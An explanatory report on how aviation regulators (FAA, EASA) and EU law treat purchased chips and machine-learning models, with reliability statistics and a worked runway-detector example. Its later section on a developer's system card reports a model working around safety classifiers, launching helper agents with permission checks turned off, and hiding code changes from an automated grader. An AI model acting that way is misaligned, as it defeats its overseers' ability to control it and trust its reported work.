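The FAA and NASA have also worked on an approach that would depend less on lists of activities. Under the Overarching Properties, an applicant would show that a product has three properties, using whatever evidence is convincing:

- Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users and the aircraft actually need.
- Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
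- Innocuity means that any part of the product which the defined behaviour does not require causes no unacceptable harm.

For the flight control microcontroller, intent would cover whether ten milliseconds is the right limit for the watchdog timer, and correctness would cover whether the timer meets that limit. Innocuity would cover whether the unused Ethernet port is harmless. An applicant could offer an ISO 26262 assessor's report as evidence of correctness without first showing that the chip maker's activities match those in DO-254.

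The FAA's *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2017), a draft by Thales engineers that does not represent agency policy, develops a related idea for commercial parts. The applicant models the chip, identifies the attributes the chip needs, such as fitness for its purpose, and shows that these are consistent with one another. According to the draft, the applicant can base the model of a commercial chip only on the limited data in the supplier's datasheet.

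Both approaches give process evidence a clearer role, but neither determines how much credit it should get. An applicant who argues from the chip maker's reviews that the chip is correct still has to explain how often such reviews miss a dangerous fault, and θ is hard to justify because the same rate is unknown.

### A model that is known to make errors

The argument from fault-freeness does not work for most machine-learning models. Suppose an avionics company buys a runway-finding network and tests it on 10,000 new camera images, and the network misses the runway in 20 of them. Its measured error rate is 0.2%, so nobody can claim that it never errs. The training record would instead have to support the claim that the error rate is below some limit.

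With this weaker claim, the calculation loses its most useful feature. The chance that a part claimed to be fault-free survives stays at or above θ however long it operates, whereas a model with even a tiny error rate will eventually fail. If a network errs on average once in a million images, its chance of processing a million images correctly is only 37%. At ten images per second, processing that many takes about 28 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with ten inputs per second would need an error rate below three in a million billion per input to meet their target for a ten-hour flight. An aircraft can tolerate some wrong outputs, for instance by comparing several images or using another sensor, so the network doesn't need so low an error rate, but the safety argument then depends on those other measures.

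In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) adapt the conservative method to imperfect classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and sometimes make errors. Their example is a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out a planned manoeuvre. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor's error rate is below a target of about one in ten billion, rather than with confidence that it has no fault. Failure-free operation then raises the assessor's confidence that the error rate is below a somewhat higher limit.

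The monitor can err by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one, and the assessor needs to know which kind of error occurred. In one case, the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who counts all errors alike then needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes the kind of error into account needs about ten trillion. If the evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would never make this kind of error, no number of correct decisions is enough, because a sceptic can conclude from the error that the monitor is bad.

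The example assumes a starting confidence of 90%. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing this figure on expert judgement about test results, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems, and they accept that this evidence may not point to a single correct value. This reliance on judgement is a weakness of the method for trained models as well as for chips.

The model's buyer can also simply test the new model, which is how the developer learned its earlier models' error rates if they were around 0.2%. The 20 errors in 10,000 images already show with 95% confidence that the new model's error rate on such images is below 0.3%. A direct test is better evidence than the record of earlier models whenever the error rate is high enough to measure. If the rate is too low to measure, the developer has no measurements of it for the earlier models either.

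### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another possible link between training and error rate. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to train it. The simplest version applies when training selects one model from M possible ones, using m examples drawn independently from the same source as the future inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ:

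true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

For a model fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on m examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e<sup>−2mt²</sup>. Training might pick any of the M models, so the proof multiplies this bound by M. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the formula.

For a neural network, M is enormous. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings. Even with a million training examples, the margin is more than 300 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have derived much tighter bounds, for example by using the fact that some trained networks can be compressed, but the error rates these bounds guarantee are still measured in percent, far above one in a billion.

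The same formula is more useful for tests on new data. If the developer fixed the model before anyone ran it on the 10,000 test images, M is 1 and the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points. Formulas designed for rare errors give a smaller margin, such as the 0.3% limit above. If the developer instead tried 1,000 versions on those images and kept the best, M is 1,000 and the margin grows to 2.2 points, because one version may have scored well by luck. The margin could be wrong if some test images were also in the training set.

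A buyer who sees only the final score needs the training record to tell these cases apart. The record is therefore useful, but only to support the assumptions behind a test result. The buyer could also avoid the problem by testing the model on images the developer has never had.

### When operation differs from the test conditions

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the runway detector misses 0.1% of runways in clear weather and 5% in fog. If 200 of the 10,000 test images show fog, we would expect about ten misses in clear weather and ten in fog, or 0.2% overall. On a route where 20% of approaches are foggy, the same network would miss 1.1%, more than five times the test rate. The network's average error rate depends on the mix of inputs, which would not matter for a correct circuit.

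*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence still counts after such a change. In its example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 scenarios without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. The 1,000 old scenarios are still worth only about 120 new ones, and the benefit levels off, so more winter driving would add little. The result depends on the assumed numbers, but the case is favourable because the car stays the same and the conditions probably get easier.

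Long operation in easy conditions can also mislead. A car on a dry, empty road may succeed thousands of times in a row because each situation resembles the last. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor doubts that successive results are independent, worst-case confidence rises with each success at first but later falls, eventually to zero, because a very long run of successes could mean that the conditions have stayed easy. Their main results cover only periods in which neither the software nor its environment changes significantly.

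The buyer of the runway detector can reduce the problem by measuring clear and foggy images separately and weighting the results for its own routes, but this takes far more tests in the rare conditions. Ten misses in 200 foggy images are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 8%, so the overall rate on the foggy route could be between 0.7% and 1.7%.

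## How European aviation guidance treats an off-the-shelf machine-learning model

EASA has proposed how the buyer of a trained model and its supplier should divide the assurance work. The proposal takes up less than two pages of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper published in March 2024 as Issue 02. The levels in the title describe how people work with the AI and are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 it may also act on its own decisions while a person oversees it.

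A concept paper is not binding. It gives applicants early notice of what EASA may expect, and EASA can apply parts of it to a project through a certification review item. EASA has also made Issue 02 the basis of its rulemaking on AI.

### Learning assurance

Since nobody can trace a trained model's weights back to requirements, EASA proposes learning assurance as the machine-learning counterpart of design assurance. The evidence comes from the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model. The applicant has to show that the model does what it should, generalises (works on inputs that were not in its training data) and is robust (keeps working in adverse conditions).

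The applicant begins with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a runway detector, this might cover distance to the runway, visibility, time of day and camera blur from vibration. The applicant then prepares three data sets: a training set for adjusting the model's weights, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set for the final measurement. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two.

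After training, the developer converts the model into what EASA calls the inference model, the form that runs on the aircraft's computer. The conversion may round numbers or rearrange calculations, so the applicant verifies the model before and after it. EASA numbers the objectives for all this work in groups, including DA for requirements and architecture, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

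### Three objectives for reuse

Section C.3.1.13 of the concept paper covers pre-trained models, including open-source models and what EASA calls COTS ML models. It adds three objectives to the general ones.

Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the impact of reusing the model before building it into a system. The applicant compares the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain and performance with what the new application needs. The assessment also covers licence restrictions, the required development level, and whether the technical documentation is adequate for that level.

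The two domains may be difficult to compare because developers can describe the same conditions in different levels of detail. The method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) produced a more detailed domain for an airborne collision avoidance system than other developers had defined for the same use. A supplier's description may similarly omit a condition that matters to the buyer.

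RU-02 requires a functional analysis confirming that the model suits the requirements and architecture of the applicant's system. For example, a model that draws a box around a runway is of little use to a system that needs the exact positions of the runway's four corners. RU-03 requires the applicant to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them, much as the hardware rules do for an unused Ethernet port.

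EASA also sorts purchased models into two categories. The applicant must still convert a category 1 model for the aircraft's computer. A category 2 model includes the inference model, for example as a software library, and has already been verified on a target platform.

### What a supplier's documents may stand for

The table shows who must satisfy the main objectives. "Documents" means the applicant takes credit from the supplier's documentation, but must satisfy the objective itself if the documentation is insufficient.

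| Objective | What it requires | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture | Applicant | Applicant |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for the training, such as the learning algorithm, the limits on error and the expected performance | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| LM-03 | State what credit the applicant seeks from the training hardware and software, and qualify them accordingly | Documents | Documents |
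| LM-04 | Give a numerical generalisation bound | Documents | Documents |
| LM-05 | Record the results of training, including error curves and performance on the validation set | Documents | Documents |
| LM-06 | Record any later optimisation that may affect behaviour, such as removing weights, and assess its effect | Documents | Documents |
| LM-07 | Balance bias against variance in choosing the type of model, and show that the training is reproducible | Documents | Documents |
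| LM-08 | Show that the chosen model's bias and variance meet the training requirements | Documents | Documents |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test set | Applicant | Not applicable |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model's behaviour against its requirements | Applicant | Not applicable |
| LM-11 | Analyse how far the result of training depends on such things as changes in the data or the random starting weights | Documents | Documents |
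| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model stays stable under small input disturbances throughout its domain | Applicant | Not applicable |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Applicant | Not applicable |
| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bound on the test set | Applicant | Not applicable |
| LM-15 | Write a description of the final model | Applicant | Not applicable |
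| DM-01 to DM-05, DM-07 | Collect, label, prepare and verify data | Applicant, for the test set | Applicant, for the test set |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Convert the model and develop it into software or hardware | Applicant | Not applicable |
| IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Verify the inference model and its integration | Applicant | Applicant |

Bias and variance have their statistical meanings here. A model with high bias is too simple for its task and makes systematic errors. A model with high variance depends too much on the particular examples in its training set, so training on slightly different examples would produce a noticeably different model.

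Documents may satisfy seven objectives, six of which concern training. These six cover the tools, the error curves, the type of model, the changes after training, and the influence of chance on the result. The applicant must still run all the tests of the finished model on its own data, even if the supplier's training record is exemplary.

The seventh, LM-04, concerns how well the finished model will perform on new data, so EASA has the applicant check the supplier's bound under LM-14. EASA concedes that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests instead deriving a bound from a large test set, which requires no information about the training. A margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would require about 1.5 million test images by the simple formula in the previous section.

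### When the documents are insufficient

An applicant could therefore satisfy LM-04 without the supplier's help, but would have difficulty meeting most of the other objectives. The training curves for LM-05 exist only if the supplier recorded them. EASA measures bias and variance under LM-08 from the model's errors on its training data, which the applicant may not have. For LM-11, an analyst might replace some training examples, add wrong labels or change the random starting weights, then retrain the model to see how much the result differs. This analysis requires the training data, the training software and enough computing power for repeated runs.

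The applicant therefore often cannot do what the fallback requires. If the documents are insufficient, the applicant may have to choose another model, train its own or persuade EASA to accept different evidence. EASA explicitly allows "other means" in this situation only for EXP-03, an objective on explaining the model's behaviour to engineers and investigators.

EASA does not define what counts as sufficient documentation. RU-01 mentions equivalent documentation that depends on the assurance level, but reviewers could interpret this differently. For LM-05, one reviewer might accept a single graph of the training error, while another might want the records of every training run the supplier abandoned.

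LM-08 is also difficult because it compares bias and variance with the training requirements, which a developer would normally set under LM-02. LM-02 does not apply to a purchased model, so the only available limits may be those the supplier chose for its own purposes. An applicant could set new limits based on its system's needs, but EASA does not require this.

EASA also requires surprisingly little checking of training data. The data objectives apply only to the applicant's test set, so none explicitly requires anyone to check the labels or coverage of the supplier's training images. EASA lists data quality among the challenges of reusing a model, and an applicant might consider it under RU-01. Otherwise, EASA relies on tests of the finished model to reveal the effects of poor training data, and these tests are best at revealing faults that appear often.

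EASA gives a supplier's process evidence a clearer role for off-the-shelf machine-learning models than for commercial chips. None of its objectives for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) chips calls for the maker's development record, so a buyer can satisfy them all without knowing how the maker reviewed the design. A missing record is a bigger problem for the buyer of a model, who must meet several objectives about training it did not observe.

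### Models that arrive ready to run

Most of the direct verification remains for category 2 models, even though six further learning objectives and five implementation objectives drop out. The applicant still measures the inference model's performance on the test set (IMP-08), checks its stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10), and tests it against the requirements (IMP-11). These objectives largely repeat LM-09, LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10, which concern the model before conversion, so the applicant tests one version of the model instead of two.

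This makes sense because only the converted version will fly. If a software library detects runways reliably on the aircraft's computer, it matters little whether an earlier version did so on the supplier's workstation.

The division is less clear for two other objectives. LM-14 has no direct counterpart among the implementation objectives, so the applicant need not formally compare the supplier's generalisation bound with its own results, although the IMP-08 test would provide the figures for that comparison. IMP-06 still applies and requires the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties. An applicant that receives only the finished library has no original to compare it with, so it would need the supplier's records or a copy of the trained model.

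### A runway detector built on a purchased vision model

Suppose an avionics company wants to mark the runway on a cockpit display. The application is realistic, since EASA's concept paper includes Daedalean's visual landing guidance system as a use case. The safety assessment assigns the function to level C. The avionics company buys a vision model that recognises 80 kinds of object, including runways and roads, and receives its weights in a file. This is a category 1 model.

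During the impact assessment under RU-01, the company finds that the supplier's documents describe daylight photographs taken in good visibility, but it also wants to operate at dusk and in fog. EASA allows an operational design domain narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, so the company could exclude fog and have the system switch off the marking when visibility is poor. It decides to test the model in fog first.

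The company gathers 10,000 images on its own flights after the supplier has released the model, so none of the images can have been in the training set, even though the supplier has not disclosed what that set contains. People then mark the runway in each image, and others check a sample of the marks so that the company can tell the model's errors from labeling mistakes.

EASA suggests checking whether the images cover the domain by dividing it into cells and counting the images in each. Five ranges of distance, four of visibility, three of light and four types of runway surface make 240 cells. If the company spreads its images evenly, each cell contains about 42. Even if the model makes no errors on those 42, its true error rate in that cell could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

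EASA's final check on the verification work is less demanding, because it calls for coverage only of every pair of conditions, such as fog with a wet runway. The example has 95 pairs, each with at least 500 images. An error-free result for a pair would limit its error rate to about 0.6%. But a fault that appears only when fog, a wet runway and low sun occur together could still go undetected.

The company now runs the tests in the table. For LM-12, it adds the slight noise the camera produces in flight and checks that the marked position hardly moves. For LM-13, it tries snow, images from outside the domain and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model fail. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they can currently prove a property only near particular inputs.

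Next, the company's engineers convert the model's 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones so that it runs fast enough. This can change the model's answers. EASA treats such a change as part of the learning process, so objective LM-06 applies to it. The supplier's documents, however good, cannot describe a change the company made, so the company must meet this objective itself.

Running the model on a bought chip raises the problem of off-the-shelf hardware again. EASA expects its guidance for airborne hardware to cover many of the devices that could run the model, but not graphics processors and other AI accelerators. Their parts can interfere with one another in very complex ways and may not process data in a predictable order. EASA has yet to write the guidance these devices need. A company could therefore be unable to trace its model and also unable to see the design of the processor that runs it.

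### Fine-tuning the model

Suppose the tests show that the model misses one runway in 20 in fog. The company could exclude fog, or it could train the model further on its own foggy images. EASA calls this further training transfer learning, and many engineers call it fine-tuning. A developer starts from the purchased weights and adjusts some or all of them for the new task. This takes far fewer images than training from scratch, because the network's early layers already detect edges, colours and changes in brightness.

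If a company fine-tunes the model, all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply again. The company must set training requirements, qualify its training tools, record the error curves, and analyse whether the training is stable and reproducible. It also needs training and validation sets, so DM-06, on dividing the data, applies again. RU-02 and RU-03 still apply to the purchased model.

EASA does not state its reasons, but they are easy to infer. The supplier's records describe weights that the company has since changed. The extra training may make a stable model unstable, or improve its performance in fog while worsening it at dusk. The company can also easily keep records of this training, since it chose the images and ran the training.

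The original 10,000 images may no longer be usable as the test set, because the company decided to fine-tune based on the model's results on them. EASA warns that improving a model after testing may invalidate the test data. The company should therefore plan for another round of flights to collect new test images.

The objectives still leave a gap in the evidence about the original training. The company can document the 20,000 foggy images it used, but perhaps not the millions of photographs used to train the purchased model. EASA calls for special attention to the starting model's documentation, version and quality assurance. It does not say what should happen if the supplier can provide little of this evidence, and for transfer learning it does not repeat the rule on taking credit from the supplier's documents. On the strictest reading, LM-05 or LM-11 would also apply to the original training,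 which would rule out many purchased models. EASA more likely means the objectives to cover the applicant's own training, because the data it requires the applicant to prepare are for the later phases.

### Reusing a model that EASA has already approved

Approval does not give a model lasting credit either. EASA considers four kinds of change to an approved model, much as objective CD-12 does for custom hardware:

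- If the detector moves to another airport, the applicant must cover the new conditions and satisfy LM-04 to LM-15 again, but keeps credit for LM-01 to LM-03.
- If it takes on another function, such as finding helipads, all the learning objectives apply.
- A new version of the training software also brings back all the learning objectives, even though the operational design domain stays the same.
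- If it moves to a new computer, the learning record keeps its credit and the applicant repeats the implementation work.

The concept paper also allows reverse engineering to supply missing records when an approved model needs a higher assurance level. Engineers might reconstruct requirements or an architecture description this way. They probably could not recover an unrecorded training curve from the final weights, since many different training runs could lead to models that behave alike.

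### Can a buyer deactivate unused functions?

A requirement like RU-03 works well for a chip, because an engineer can turn off the clock signal to an unused part. The vision model in the example has 79 functions that the company does not need, and EASA says the company should deactivate all of them but does not explain how.

The simplest case is a network with a shared body and a separate output section for each task. The company can delete the sections that detect vehicles or buildings and keep the one for runways. If the runway section takes no input from the others, its outputs will be exactly the same as before, and the company can confirm this by comparing the two versions on the same images.

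In many classifiers, however, the outputs depend on one another. The network gives each class a score *s*, and the softmax formula makes each probability proportional to e<sup>*s*</sup>. Suppose a picture of a straight road gets a score of 3 for "road", 1 for "runway" and 0 for "neither". The probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%. If the company deletes the road class because it thinks it does not need it, the same scores give a 73% probability of a runway. A display that marks anything above 50% would then show the road as a runway.

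The company can avoid this by keeping the road class in the model but hiding its result from the pilot. The class remains active in the calculation, so whether this counts as deactivation depends on the purpose of RU-03. Hiding the result is enough if that purpose is to stop the system from giving unverified answers.

Deleting the unused outputs is not enough to ensure that unused functions cannot disturb the one in use. The weights that help the model recognise roads also help it recognise runways, since both have long straight edges. In its discussion of transfer learning, EASA observes that what the early layers learn may not be specific to one task. Removing the shared weights would damage the runway detector, but leaving them keeps whatever else they do. The shared layers have no separate part that could be disabled, as an unused hardware block can be by cutting its clock.

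An applicant can therefore meet RU-03 for the outputs of such a model, but not literally for everything it has learned. A sensible applicant would state this limit in its plans and use the robustness tests to look for interference. It might photograph runways with vehicles, painted letters or nearby roads, and check whether objects that the model once learned to recognise cause it to misplace the runway marking. If engineers also remove weights, they should treat this as an optimisation under LM-06 and repeat the tests.

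Language models are a harder case because one network may translate, write code and answer questions through the same output, and the user's text determines which it does. The applicant could filter requests and answers, but the filter might miss unusual wording. The applicant could also train the model to refuse tasks other than the intended one, but that would be fine-tuning and would make all the learning objectives apply again.

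### Language models and criticality limits in the later drafts

Issue 02 leaves language models to later guidance, although EASA reports that Lufthansa Group has already investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on one. Issue 02 also excludes models that keep learning in operation. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to components at level D, partly because its generalisation bounds are harder to establish.

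On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. On its page for the notice, EASA describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it leaves generative AI, including language models, to a later extension. A buyer of a language model would therefore have to wait for that extension, although the proposed rules could cover a buyer of a conventional vision model. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA considers the new general framework for all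 aviation sectors the proposal's most significant change. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate this framework into the regulations for each aviation domain.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds level 3, advanced automation in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent.

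*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that these chapters bring language models into scope and allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict criticality limits and with careful evaluation of performance. The essay does not give the limits, so it is unclear from it whether a purchased language model could support a function at level C or only at level D. Limiting criticality is a plausible approach, because when the supplier's record is thin and testing cannot cover every request, the remaining safeguard is to restrict the harm a wrong answer could do.

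The same essay describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit", which could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor, and one of its governance boards would decide each case. The draft also includes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to gather service experience. This could help the buyer of a model, who can collect evidence about its behaviour in flight without the supplier's cooperation.

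EASA still described Issue 03 as a proposal in September 2026. In a paper for a meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) suggested that an authority ask what documentation and audit access it needs, what it can review directly, and what may require independent assessment. The paper also discusses AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified according to the risk. Here too, the amount of evidence needed about the tool depends on how much its output is directly verified.

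### The industry standard and the FAA

Applicants will also need a detailed standard for carrying out this work. A joint committee formed by SAE International and EUROCAE in 2019 is writing one, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-254 does for hardware. Contributors come from industry, universities and the authorities.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not learn in operation, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft. Applicants may not use the standard if the safety assessment calls for a level above C. The runway display in the example would qualify, but a model that commands the control surfaces at level A would not. The committee regards the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

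The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. It also states that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including a permitted error rate. A correct runway detector would then be one that misses no more runways than its requirements allow, which the applicant has to measure.

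The standard's schedule has slipped several times. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year as the new date. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

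EASA wrote general objectives for machine learning before approving the first applications, while the FAA, which began formal work on the subject around 2022, prefers to learn from concrete projects. It handles them through issue papers, which it also uses for complex commercial chips. An American applicant with a purchased model would therefore have to agree with the FAA, project by project, on how much the supplier's training record can count.

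## What developers of general-purpose models put on record

EASA would let a supplier's documents satisfy some of its learning objectives, so a buyer needs to know what suppliers write down. The best-known suppliers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Suppose an airline wants to build a troubleshooting assistant on one of these models, similar to the one Lufthansa Group investigated. A mechanic describes a fault, and the assistant suggests likely causes and the relevant pages of the manual. The airline cannot read the developer's internal training records, so it has to start from the system card, a report on tests and known weaknesses that the developer publishes with the model.

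### One system card and the records DO-254 expects

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same weights. Fable blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers.

Anthropic describes the training in about half a page. It used publicly available web material, open and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates, filtered the data, and then trained the model further to follow Claude's constitution, a published statement of values. The description gives no quantities or list of sources. Anthropic released version 5.2 ten weeks later, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful change in this part of the new card.

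The table compares the 5.1 card with the main records that DO-254 expects.

| DO-254 record | Finding | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Partial | A policy for assessing catastrophic risks, but no plan for the training |
| Requirements | Partial | Intended values and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no required accuracy for a given task |
| Traceability | Mostly absent | Links from some risk thresholds to tests, but none from intended behaviour to training data |
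| Verification results | Present | Test results in seven areas, mostly for the final version |
| Configuration control | Partial | The version and safeguards behind each test, but no history of changes during training |
| Problem reports | Partial | Faults from testing and internal use, but no numbered list with workarounds |
| Independent process assurance | Absent | Outside tests of the model, but no outside check that the developers followed their plans |

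The card is strongest on direct verification. Its tests cover subjects including software engineering, protein design and legal work, but not aircraft maintenance, so the airline would still have to run its own tests.

Some of the problem reports are more useful to the airline than further test scores. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, an airline that tested 1,000 outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing no such case, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But a chip maker's erratum usually also identifies the conditions that trigger a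 fault and a way to avoid them. For the model, the airline would have to work these out itself.

The card also has a section on the training data, which covers cheating and lying in training exercises and signs that the model recognised it was being graded. This is process evidence, and Anthropic sometimes follows up such a finding with a test. On its Transparency Hub, a website with short summaries of its models, Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Anthropic then gave its models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. A reader can trace the fault to the test, but not to any change in training meant to correct it.

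The summaries also show why configuration control matters. Anthropic lists user data among the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, says Sonnet 5.5's training mix "may" include some, and does not mention user data when describing Fable 5.1's training. An engineer cannot tell whether Anthropic trained these models on different kinds of data or only described the data differently. Under DO-254, the developer would have to identify each version of the design data.

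Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card. One outside tester, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before METR approved the final text. Neither Anthropic's tests nor METR's assessment was process assurance as DO-254 uses the term.

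Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover the company's models and safeguards over several months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report has 186 pages and discloses a gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic missed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to welcome them because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

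### What EU law makes a developer tell its customers

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and provide it to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

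Annex XII sets the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the means of distribution, and the software and tools needed for integration
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the developer selected and prepared them

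From this, the airline could learn how much of a maintenance manual fits into one request, but not how the training error developed or how much the result depended on chance, which EASA asks about in LM-05 and LM-11. Annex XI requires a fuller record that includes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the amount of data and the computing power used. But the developer must provide this record only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only if they request it.

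The Model Documentation Form combines the two lists. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. The form marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A developer that signs the code also agrees to answer those companies' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Anthropic's card lists the code among the regimes its compliance framework covers, and names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

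Article 53 leaves out many models that an avionics company might buy. It covers only general-purpose models, so the supplier of a vision model that recognises 80 kinds of object would probably owe its customers nothing under the article. Developers are also exempt from the documentation duty if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A buyer may therefore receive a model's weights without the Annex XII documentation.

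A buyer could get more under Article 25. A company that builds a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. They can tailor the agreement to a particular use, for example by including test results for the buyer's own task or notice before a model changes. Article 25 also makes a company legally responsible as the provider if it repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. Trade secrets remain protected here too.

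The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

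An avionics company will not get the agreement described in Article 25 on either date. The Act groups aviation with other sectors that have their own safety legislation, and most of its high-risk provisions do not apply directly to products in that group. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements cover areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but do not include Article 25. The avionics company would therefore have to negotiate its own terms with the developer. It could probably still rely on Article 53, which applies to the model's developer whatever the customer builds. If the airline's assistant only advises mechanics, it may not count as high-risk, and then Article 25 would not help the airline either.

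### METR compares a public report with the private record

In 2026, METR had a rare chance to compare a developer's public account with the records behind it. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this claim to investors. Anthropic then gave METR access to a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

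According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR again took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

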